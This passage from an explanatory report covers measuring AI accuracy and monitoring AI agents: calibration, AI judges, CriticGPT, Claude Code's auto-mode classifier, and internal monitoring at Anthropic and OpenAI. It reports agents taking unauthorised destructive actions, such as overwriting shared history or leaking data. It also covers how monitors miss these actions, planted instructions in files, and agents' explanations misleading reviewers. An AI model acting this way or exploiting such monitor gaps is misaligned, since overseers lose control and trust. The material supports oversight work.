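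The teams with Alice passed fewer rings than all-human teams, even though she knew the task and her teammates did not. The gap was negligible for the largest rings and significant for the smaller ones. Alice's teammates pressed their controls more often than participants in all-human teams, talked less, and had wider pupils, a sign of arousal. The performance gap didn't close, although they trusted her more after each of the three sessions and by the last one rated her about as helpful as other teams rated their human speed pilot.

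Trust was therefore a poor guide to how well these teams performed. Reduced talking can't explain the whole gap, because the all-human teams also did better in trials where nobody was allowed to speak. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to the presence of a supposed AI teammate, but their design doesn't isolate that cause, because the all-human teams flew in a separate phase with different people. Alice also used a monitor instead of a headset, and her operator had trained to behave consistently, which may have made her less adaptable than a beginner. A fairer test would give every team the same expert and tell only half the teams that she is an AI.

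### More code, fewer extra releases

Organisations that can't easily measure results often count activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared several counts using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers and tracked how their work changed. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

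The increase was much smaller at later stages of development. The 180% rise in commits corresponded to 50% more projects and 30% more releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total usage. A software company with similar results could therefore correctly report either that AI had nearly tripled its developers' commits or that it had raised their releases by less than a third.

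Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and prepare it for release, and AI is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, where a value near zero means that neither can replace the other. As a rough illustration, suppose output depends equally on the amount of code, C, and the human work around it, H. With that elasticity, output is proportional to

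(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C rises to 2.8 times its old level and H stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. After that increase in C, more code would hardly help, but more capacity for checking and deciding would still raise output.

Releases are a better measure than commits, but a release may contain anything from one small correction to a year's work. Total app usage is limited by the hours people can spend on apps, so useful new apps may replace older ones without raising the total. Developers also choose when to adopt a tool, and some may do so as they start a busy project. Matching can't fully correct for this.

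A claims office would have the same problem if it counted drafts per hour. It might also track how often handlers accept the agent's drafts, but a 98% acceptance rate could mean either that the agent is excellent or that handlers don't read its drafts.

### What a team needs to record

To learn whether the handler and the agent work well together, the insurer needs to know how each does alone and what eventually happens to the claims. The agent's unaided work is easy to collect because the agent writes its draft before the handler sees it. If the insurer stores every draft with the final decision, it can see what the handler changed.

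To compare the team with the agent alone, the insurer only needs to judge the drafts the handler changed, because the others have the same result either way. In the example above, the handler might correct 5 of the agent's errors in 100 claims and spoil 8 of its correct drafts, which would put the team 3 percentage points behind the agent. An expert who doesn't know which version came from the agent could judge those 13 cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the insurer would need about 1,100 claims with both versions on record, or about 2,000 in each group if it compared separate sets of claims.

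Developers who plan with an agent and correct it as it works have no unedited draft from the agent to store for comparison. To get one, they would have to let the agent do a sample of tasks by itself. If the agent can't finish a task alone, it may be more useful to compare different ways of dividing the work between the developer and the agent.

To measure accuracy without AI, the insurer should randomly select the claims that handlers decide before seeing a draft, so that handlers can't hold back the claims they most want help with, as METR's developers did with their tasks. The insurer also has to repeat the measurement. If handlers lose skill and their accuracy without AI falls from 80% to 75% while the team's stays at 85%, augmentation rises from 5 points to 10 even though the team has not improved.

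Average results can hide what happens when the agent fails, so evaluations should also cover failures. The National Academies committee describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves performance while everything works but can make it worse when something breaks. An insurer can separately check results on claims unlike those the agent has handled before, and measure how long handlers take to recover when the agent stops working.

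Disputes and reopened claims reveal few wrongful payments, and they miss customers who give up after being wrongly refused. The insurer therefore has to re-examine a random sample of closed claims, both paid and refused, some months later. It should also record the handlers' time and the cost of each error, because a team can make more mistakes than the agent alone and still save the company money.

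## Can an AI system's accuracy be tracked without checking every answer?

An insurer can measure its AI agent's accuracy by re-examining a random sample of closed claims, but it has to pay experts for the work and wait months for the outcomes. Software can give cheaper and faster signs of trouble. The agent can state its confidence in each draft, a statistical test can show whether the incoming claims have changed, and a second AI system can judge all the drafts. Any of these signs can be badly wrong, and the insurer can only find out how wrong by having people check some answers, though a few hundred may be enough.

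### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the tokens it chose had low probabilities, the answer may be wrong. But a correct sentence may also get a low probability just because there were many other ways to phrase it. Developers also need access to the probabilities, which companies that sell closed models often don't provide.

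Developers can more simply ask any model to rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 100. They can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This takes several times as much computation, and it will rate a model as confident if it makes the same mistake every time.

Another approach is to train a second model on past cases to predict when the first one will be right. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, by Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, describes such a pair of models for simulated surveillance of Arctic shipping. One model learns from human operators how to rate the threat from a vessel. The second learns when the first is likely to be right and gives each rating a reliability score between 0 and 1.

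The survey of error detection in *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) adds two methods that don't need a confidence figure. Developers can train several models for the same task and learn which disagreements between them point to an error. They can also check outputs against rules. For example, a payout above the policy limit counts as an error however confident the agent is.

### Scoring the confidence

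A common score for calibration is the expected calibration error, which *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) defines by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence, usually ten. The score is the sum over all groups of

(share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

A system can get a perfect score of 0 without being useful. In the earlier example of Maya and Paul, Paul would score 0 by reporting 70% every time. Maya scores 0.21, although only her confidence shows which answers to recheck.

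*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) therefore recommends reporting a measure of accuracy alongside calibration. One such measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Maya's score of 0.09 is better than Paul's 0.21 because lower scores are better. Researchers also use the AUC to measure whether a system or a person is more confident when they succeed than when they fail.

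### Answering or abstaining

An operator can use a system's confidence by setting a threshold. The system answers when its confidence is above the threshold and otherwise abstains, leaving the case to a person or another system. A higher threshold means fewer wrong answers but also fewer answers overall.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, provide figures for this trade-off. They gave 646 difficult questions to agents built on five open models. Most of the questions required long web searches for obscure facts, and the agents could make up to 80 tool calls per question. The agents stated their confidence at every step. Averaged over the models and sets of questions, they failed about 62% of the time. From the precision and hit rates that Li and colleagues report for confidence at the last step, one can work out roughly what each threshold would do to 100 questions:

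| Threshold | Questions answered | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 38% |
| 80% | 70 | 52% |
| 90% | 46 | 68% |

The threshold helps a great deal, but even at 90%, about a third of the remaining answers are wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and on what happens to the other 54 questions.

Flagging answers as possibly wrong can be worthwhile even when many of the flagged answers are correct. Shakarian cites a system for mathematical problems in which fewer than half of the flagged answers were wrong (a precision of 0.488). The system sent flagged answers to a more powerful model and solved 87.7% of the problems overall. A false alarm led only to an unnecessary second attempt. The same precision could be too low if a person had to examine every flagged answer.

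### Confidence during long tasks

At the end of a run, the agents' stated confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUC of 0.85. It did better than token probabilities and, in most comparisons, better than agreement across eight runs, which requires eight times as many runs. Halfway through a run, no measure had an average AUC above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70.

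Li and colleagues attribute this to how often agents change direction while searching. On one set of questions, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. Confidence in the middle of a run is therefore often confidence in a search that the agent will soon abandon. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, and at the next step it opened a page about the right man.

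Li and colleagues found that agents got more answers right, for the same number of steps, by finishing and then starting again if their final confidence was low than by stopping to rethink whenever their confidence dropped. Starting again works for research because a wrong answer does no harm until someone uses it. But an agent that sends payments or deletes files may already have done the damage by the last step, so an online monitor, which has to stop an action before it takes effect, can't wait for the agent's final confidence.

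Coding agents gave better early signals. On 89 command-line tasks, the AUC for three models ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and from 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that agents change direction less often in such tasks because their commands can alter files or other parts of the system, which limits what they can do next.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues got much worse results for coding in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). They gave 100 programming tasks to agents based on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then asked a second agent based on the same model how likely the finished code was to be correct. The reviewing agents predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, but the actual rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. The reviewing agents' AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than chance.

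The difference may arise because Kaddour and colleagues let the reviewing agents read the code but not run it, whereas the command-line agents could see whether their own commands worked. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that tools for gathering evidence make agents severely overconfident, while tools for verifying a result keep their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. But the two coding studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is only a guess.

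Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before stating their confidence. This reduced the calibration error of the OpenAI-based reviewer from 0.42 to 0.30. A standard statistical correction, which replaces each stated confidence with the success rate usually observed at that confidence, reduced the error to 0.01. Neither method made that reviewer better at telling good code from bad. Someone who knows that a stated "73%" usually corresponds to a 35% success rate can estimate fairly well how often the agent succeeds, but still can't tell which tasks it failed. For the other two models, looking for bugs may also have made the reviewers better at telling good code from bad, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

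Overconfidence also appears in other kinds of work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents based on GPT-5.1 on five sets of tasks and found them overconfident on all five, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) asked a supervising agent how often repeating a data analysis with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive result. Its answers correlated with the results of repeated analyses at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and at 0.18 when they didn't. Most of its answers were between 30 and 70 out of 100, whatever the analysis.

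Training may make confidence estimates more accurate. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a separate model that learns from a whole run, for example from how uncertain the early steps were and how confidence changed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains the agent itself. The agent attempts each task several times, and the training rewards it at every step for how closely its stated confidence matched the eventual outcome. The paper reports that this turns a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal. If so, the poor early signals that Li and colleagues found may partly reflect the lack of such training. It is not yet known whether the method works on long searches in which the agent changes direction eight times.

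### Drift and changed inputs

Good confidence figures help with single answers, but an insurer also has to notice when its agent's accuracy changes. The classic tool for this is the control chart, which manufacturers have used since the 1920s. Suppose the insurer checks 200 randomly chosen drafts every week and usually finds errors in 8% of them. Chance will make that share vary from week to week, with a standard deviation of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 200), or 1.9 percentage points. The chart's upper limit is usually three standard deviations above the normal rate, so here the limit is about 13.8%. Finding 28 or more wrong drafts in a week would exceed it, which rarely happens by chance alone and is therefore a reason to investigate.

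A high limit prevents false alarms but delays real ones. If the agent's error rate rose to 12%, there would be only about a 22% chance of an alarm each week, so the insurer would wait four or five weeks on average for one. Charts that add up small deviations over several weeks detect such a change sooner.

A control chart of errors still requires someone to check drafts, but software can test inputs on its own by comparing new cases with old ones on the day they arrive. For example, if a hospital uses an AI system to look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, software could compare this month's images with those on which the hospital tested the system, by brightness, patients' ages or how many were taken at the bedside.

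With enough images, the test will detect changes that hardly matter. If 40% of 10,000 earlier images and 42% of 10,000 recent ones were taken at the bedside, the difference would be highly significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.004). Even a large change needn't make the system less accurate. Suppose it detects 80% of the patients with fluid and correctly clears 90% of those without. If the hospital starts to X-ray healthier people, and the share with fluid falls from 38% to 10%, accuracy rises from 86% to 89%. Yet the share of its alarms that are correct drops from 83% to 47%, for the same reason that a larger share of alarms are false when a claims agent improves.

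Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, simulated this change by drawing test sets of real X-rays in which between 5% and 95% showed fluid. The system detected the same share of cases and cleared the same share of healthy patients in each set, but its precision and overall accuracy changed. An alarm about inputs is therefore a reason to check some answers, but it gives little indication of what the check will find.

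Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. Suppose an insurer used to cover spoiled food after a 12-hour power cut but now requires 24 hours. The claims may look just like last year's, but some of the agent's usual decisions will be wrong. Engineers call this concept drift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model may remain confident in predictions that have become incorrect. When that happens, neither the model's confidence nor a test on its inputs will reveal the problem.

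### Estimating accuracy from average confidence

If an AI system's confidence is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. Such a system should get about 88% of its answers right if it is 88% confident on average, and calculating this estimate doesn't require checking any answers. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, showed how to put a margin of error on the estimate. In tests on artificial data, the simple average often beat more complicated methods, but the best method depended heavily on the case.

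The same idea can be used to estimate missed cases and false alarms. Suppose the hospital's system flags 100 images with an average confidence of 85% and clears 900 with an average confidence of 97%. If those figures are well calibrated, about 85 of the flagged patients and 27 of the cleared patients have fluid around the lungs. The system has then detected about 85 of 112 cases, or 76%.

The hospital can correct for a system's known overconfidence. Suppose the system was 86% accurate in testing but 90% confident on average. If its average confidence later falls to 87%, the hospital subtracts the same 4 points and estimates an accuracy of 83%. Another method is to find the confidence level that 86% of the test answers exceeded, then use the share of new answers that exceed it as the accuracy estimate. Both methods rely on the relation between confidence and accuracy staying the same.

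Flühmann and colleagues tested several of these methods on three public collections with a total of nearly half a million chest X-rays. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points for new images from the same collection as the training images, and by about 5 points for images from the other collections. The plain average of confidence was much less reliable for estimating the share of cases that a system detects, and it gave very poor estimates of precision. Methods that corrected flagged and cleared images separately did best overall.

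All the methods had trouble when the share of patients with fluid changed, because the same confidence figure then corresponds to a different chance of fluid. Suppose that 38% of patients have fluid and that an image with a confidence of 80% has an 80% chance of showing it. If only 10% of patients have fluid, an identical image has a chance of about 42%. The system's confidence depends only on the image, so it stays at 80%. Averaging such figures makes the system's alarms seem far more precise than they are.

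In another test, Flühmann and colleagues trained a system on images in which two white bars usually appeared when the patient had fluid around the lungs, and it learned to rely on the bars. When they tested it on images where the bars were misleading, its accuracy fell. The estimates of its accuracy fell too, but not far enough, so a hospital using them would have noticed the problem but underestimated how bad it was.

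*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tries to reduce such errors by correcting the confidence for each diagnosis separately, since overconfidence often differs for rare conditions. This helps with an imbalance already present in the test data, but no correction fitted to old data can guarantee that the calibration still holds. Average confidence is therefore least dependable after the data has drifted, which is when an organisation most needs it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which applies the method to software that screens for unsafe content, says that the mathematics supports the estimate "within calibration, not through drift".

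For language-model agents, an accuracy estimate based on average confidence can be badly wrong from the start. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the OpenAI-based reviewer's average confidence implied that the coding agent succeeded 73% of the time, but the actual rate was 35%.

### Correcting an AI judge with a small sample

People can correct a biased estimate by checking a random sample of answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how to combine many cheap predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. To monitor an agent, the predictions can be the verdicts of an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output, and the measurements can be people's verdicts on a small sample. The estimated pass rate is

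judge's pass rate on the unchecked answers − (judge's pass rate − people's pass rate, both on the checked answers)

The part in brackets measures how much too generous the judge is. Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers that nobody has checked. People then check another 200 random answers, of which the judge passes 91% and people pass 84%. The judge is 7 points too generous, so the estimate is 90 − 7 = 83%. The verdicts on the 200 answers might divide like this:

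| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 164 | 18 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 14 |

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the difference / 200 + variance of the judge's verdicts / 10,000)

The difference between the two verdicts is 1 for 18 answers, −1 for 4 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 22/200 − 0.07², or about 0.105. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is negligible after division by 10,000. The margin is about 4.5 percentage points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give an estimate of 84% with a margin of 5.1 points.

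Without the judge, people would have to check about 250 answers to get a margin of 4.5 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts saved them only about 50 checks. More verdicts would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 answers people checked.

A poor judge can make the margin wider than it would be with human verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by calculating from the data how much weight to give the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to language models, notes that with the best weight the margin is in theory never wider than with human verdicts alone. In the example, the best weight is about two-thirds, which reduces the margin to 4.3 points, the same reduction that about 75 extra human checks would give.

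### Why high agreement can save so little work

The judge in the example would save few human checks, even though it agrees with people on 178 of the 200 answers, or 89%. A judge that passed every answer would agree with people 84% of the time and save no checks, since it would give the same verdict on good and bad answers. The judge in the example is not much better, because it passes 18 of the 32 answers that people reject.

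What limits the saving is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that with a correlation of ρ, a judge can make each human check worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

checks, however many answers it grades. The correlation in the example is 0.53, so 200 human checks can never be worth more than about 278. To make each check worth ten, the judge would need a correlation of about 0.95.

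Dorner and colleagues also proved that if the judge grades correctly no more often than the system answers correctly, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half of the human checks. In their experiments it usually saved less, except when strong models graded a much weaker one. The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the model. A new agent is often about as capable as the best available judge, so this limit often applies in practice. A judge can do better when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

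The judge's bias can also change from one agent to the next. If an insurer replaces its agent and the judge's pass rate rises from 90% to 93%, the new agent may be better, or it may make mistakes that the judge overlooks more often. Dorner and colleagues showed that with 90% agreement, the judge's verdicts alone can in the worst case rank two agents in the wrong order even when their true pass rates differ by almost 20 points. The insurer therefore needs people to check a new sample of the new agent's answers.

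### What the sample has to be like

People have to choose the checked answers at random from the same stream as the unchecked ones. If handlers check only the drafts that look doubtful, the 7-point correction applies to those drafts and may be wrong for the others. It may also be wrong if the insurer reuses last year's sample after its customers or rules have changed. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the judge's verdicts must be independent of the sample, so developers shouldn't adjust the judge until it agrees with people on the same 200 answers. If these conditions hold, a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

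The method can also correct estimates based on confidence. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) replaces the judge's pass rate with a model's own average confidence, then corrects it using a small sample of answers checked by people. This removes the main weakness of average confidence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds into the estimate how often the judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones, which would be 98% and 56% in the example.

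All these corrections treat the human verdict as correct. If the human checkers miss the same errors as the judge, the estimate will be too high, and the margin of error won't reflect the overestimate.

A sample of 200 is also too small to reliably detect small changes in accuracy or rare errors. If the insurer repeats the exercise every month, the margin on the difference between two months is about 6.4 points, so the insurer could easily miss a fall in accuracy from 83% to 79%. To reduce the margin on each month's estimate to 2 points, people would have to check about 1,100 answers a month, compared with 1,300 without the judge. If the agent makes a very expensive mistake once in 1,000 claims, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including at least one.

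## Can one AI system check another's work?

An AI judge used only to estimate how often an agent is right can make many mistakes and still be useful, because people can correct its estimate by checking a small sample. An insurer may also want a second AI system to find individual drafts that are wrong or to stop bad payments, and any fault that system misses may reach a customer. In several tests, AI reviewers caught more faults than people did, but two AI systems often miss the same faults. Companies' published monitoring figures rarely include how many faults get through.

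### What a reviewer receives and returns

Whoever sets up an AI reviewer has to decide what to show it. A reviewer that receives only the finished draft has little to read, but it may not be able to tell how the agent reached its conclusion. Suppose the agent searches the records for the wrong town, finds no power cut, and refuses a claim. The refusal may still read well. A reviewer that also receives the agent's actions can find the mistaken search. One that receives the whole record, including the agent's reasoning, may also find out why the agent chose that town, but it has much more to process, and the agent's account of its own work may mislead it.

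Human reviewers have the same problem. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI risk organisation. The researchers point out that a coding agent submits its code with a write-up of what it did and why. People who read the write-up tend to accept the agent's stated intent, so their review is less independent than it looks.

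The reviewer also needs a standard to judge the draft against. It can use fixed rules, such as the payout limit in the policy, but these cover only the faults somebody foresaw. It can instead check whether the agent did what the user wanted, which covers more but requires it to interpret requests that are often vague.

A yes-or-no verdict is enough to block a payment, but a handler who has to correct the draft needs to know what is wrong with it. After a run of forty steps, she also needs to know where the agent went wrong. In the refused claim, every step after the search may be sound reasoning from a false premise, so a reviewer could recognise that the refusal is wrong and still place the error in the last step, where the agent wrote the refusal.

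Finally, the reviewer can work online, usually with only seconds to decide, or offline, after the session has ended. An offline reviewer can read the whole session and compare it with others, but by then the insurer may have sent the payment.

### An AI critic for code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early AI reviewer of finished work. CriticGPT is a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, trained to read a question and an answer containing code, then quote passages from the answer and comment on them.

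To test CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explained each one. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Contractors also rated critiques of the same code against each other, without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT to write critiques that people would rate highly.

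CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time when contractors had inserted the bugs, and 63% of the time when ChatGPT had made the errors. CriticGPT had an advantage on the inserted bugs because they resembled its training material. ChatGPT's errors were ones that a person had already noticed, which probably helped the human reviewers.

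McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' worse performance relative to the models mainly to shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. They think some people could surely outperform the models. The result compares the models with the contractors OpenAI employed, so it is weaker evidence about the best programmers.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Its longer critiques included more real bugs, but also more invented ones and more trivial complaints. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and less often added their own. The contractors and CriticGPT together caught about as many bugs as the AI critics alone and invented fewer. The contractors seem to have helped mostly by removing false alarms.

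Raters agreed with one another more when they had a description of the known bug. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that score an AI judge by its agreement with experts, because experts may disagree when nobody knows the right answer, and the judge can't agree with all of them.

AI reviewers have since become routine at companies such as the software firm that He and colleagues studied. The reviewing agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were barely better than chance at telling successful code from failures, which is much worse than CriticGPT's results might suggest. But CriticGPT had to point out a bug in code that usually had one, while these agents had to judge whether the finished work was correct. A reviewer that can find something to criticise in almost any code may be good at pointing out bugs but poor at judging whether code is correct.

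### How auto mode screens actions

Critics like CriticGPT review what a model has written, but an agent can do damage before it finishes its work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an online monitor for Claude Code. Users had been approving 93% of the agent's permission requests, and Anthropic wanted an AI classifier to make most of these decisions for them.

Claude Code first applies simple rules, which let it read and search files without a further check. They also let it edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect those edits later. Most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the classifier.

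The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the exact actions the agent takes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of the agent's searches and commands, because a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate program scans these results and warns the agent about suspicious text. On Anthropic's test of dangerous actions, the classifier performed worse when it received the explanations and results as well. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had clearly requested.

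The standard is whether the user authorised the action, not just whether it would serve her goal. If she asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), it isn't allowed to delete the shared copies on a server, because she may have meant only her own. More than twenty rules list what to block by default, such as mass deletion, sending internal data elsewhere and switching off logs.

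The classifier first answers yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to take over.

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, on dangerous actions from real sessions and on artificial attempts to leak data:

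| | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 real dangerous actions) | Misses (1,000 artificial leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the first has flagged, so it removes false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. It reduces the number of ordinary actions blocked by mistake from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40. Even so, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17% of the blocks would be correct. That would be too many false alarms if a developer had to review each block, but here the agent usually only has to try one other approach.

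The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these actions because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at recognising those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared project's history. Anthropic couldn't find a change to the instructions that fixed this and did more good than harm. It advised people who carefully review every action on important systems to continue doing so.

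### Auto mode against human approval

Few users seem to review commands carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests in August 2026. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate may be right. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, and Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve commands out of habit.

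It tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (The dangerous command never actually ran.) From the totals that Anthropic reports, one can work out how the 1,053 cases divide:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
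| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode caught 89%. People refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline similar to the one Mackworth found in people watching his clock. Auto mode's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

Developers may be more careful at work than the testers were, because the testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused in this experiment, so auto mode might have done better by blocking too much. The 0.4% false alarm rate cited earlier makes this unlikely, but it comes from a different test and an earlier version.

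Records from real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These records are weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

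Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the cases tested. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. In response, Anthropic gave auto mode's classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

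Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a far higher miss rate, 81%, from a separate test of 128 ambiguous requests in software operations. Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. The test used deliberately ambiguous cases, so the 81% doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary work, and neither does Apollo's 7%. But the test does show that a monitor can miss faults because its designers chose not to send them to it, and a better classifier wouldn't catch those.

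### A billion decisions, and no miss rate

The most detailed public figures on AI monitoring at work come from Anthropic's internal use. In June 2026, Help Net Security described the monitoring of internal coding agents at Anthropic and OpenAI as entirely offline, so a warning could arrive after a developer had already added the code to the shared program. People at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week.

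By August, Anthropic was also using an online monitor to screen every action before an agent carried it out. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000.

A second system reviews the agents' work offline. It flagged one or two transcripts per 1,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that roughly 100,000 transcripts are flagged each week and that all of them go through another automated review. If both weekly figures are right, people see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

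The online monitor blocked at least 21,000 actions in August (a billion divided by 47,000), or nearly 700 a day. It may have stopped almost every harmful action or only a small share. The number of blocks depends on the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and Anthropic's figures include none of the three.

A monitor that blocks 21,000 actions could be missing 10% of the harmful ones or 90%. It would miss 10% if the agents attempted 20,000 harmful actions and it blocked 18,000 of them, along with 3,000 harmless ones. It would miss 90% if the agents attempted 100,000 harmful actions and it blocked 10,000 of them, along with 11,000 harmless ones.

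The offline figures don't show how well one AI system can check another's work. A low rate of flagged transcripts could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the second system rarely detects it when they do. The number of weekly cases, 50, may depend as much on how many people are available to read them as on how many are worth reading.

If only one decision in 47,000 led to a block, the monitor can't have wrongly blocked more than about 0.002% of harmless decisions. That is nearly 200 times lower than the 0.4% in the published test of auto mode. The gap may exist because the August count includes many routine decisions that auto mode would never send to its classifier, or because the August monitor blocks only much more serious actions, in which case it would probably miss more of the lesser ones. Either way, one can't simply apply that test's 17% miss rate to the billion decisions.

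Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures that would let the public follow how well AI companies oversee their agents. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists them as how much activity a company monitors, how long review takes and how often it flags an agent's behaviour. A company could do well on all three even if its monitor misses most faults.

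### How to look for what a monitor misses

To estimate a miss rate, someone has to examine actions that the monitor allowed. If faults are very rare, a simple random sample is of little use. In the example with 90,000 missed actions in a billion decisions, a random sample of 10,000 allowed actions would contain, on average, fewer than one missed action.

OpenAI uses automated review to examine a much larger sample. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes its monitoring system, which has several layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, simple classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. These classifiers take little compute, and OpenAI has set them to allow many false alarms. An AI reviewer then checks everything they flag, along with a random 5% of what they don't.

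Suppose the classifiers clear a million sessions and the AI reviewer finds 10 real faults among the 50,000 in the random sample. The classifiers have then probably missed about 200 faults in total. The true number will be higher if the reviewer misses some too, so the estimate depends on the reviewer's miss rate, which someone also has to measure.

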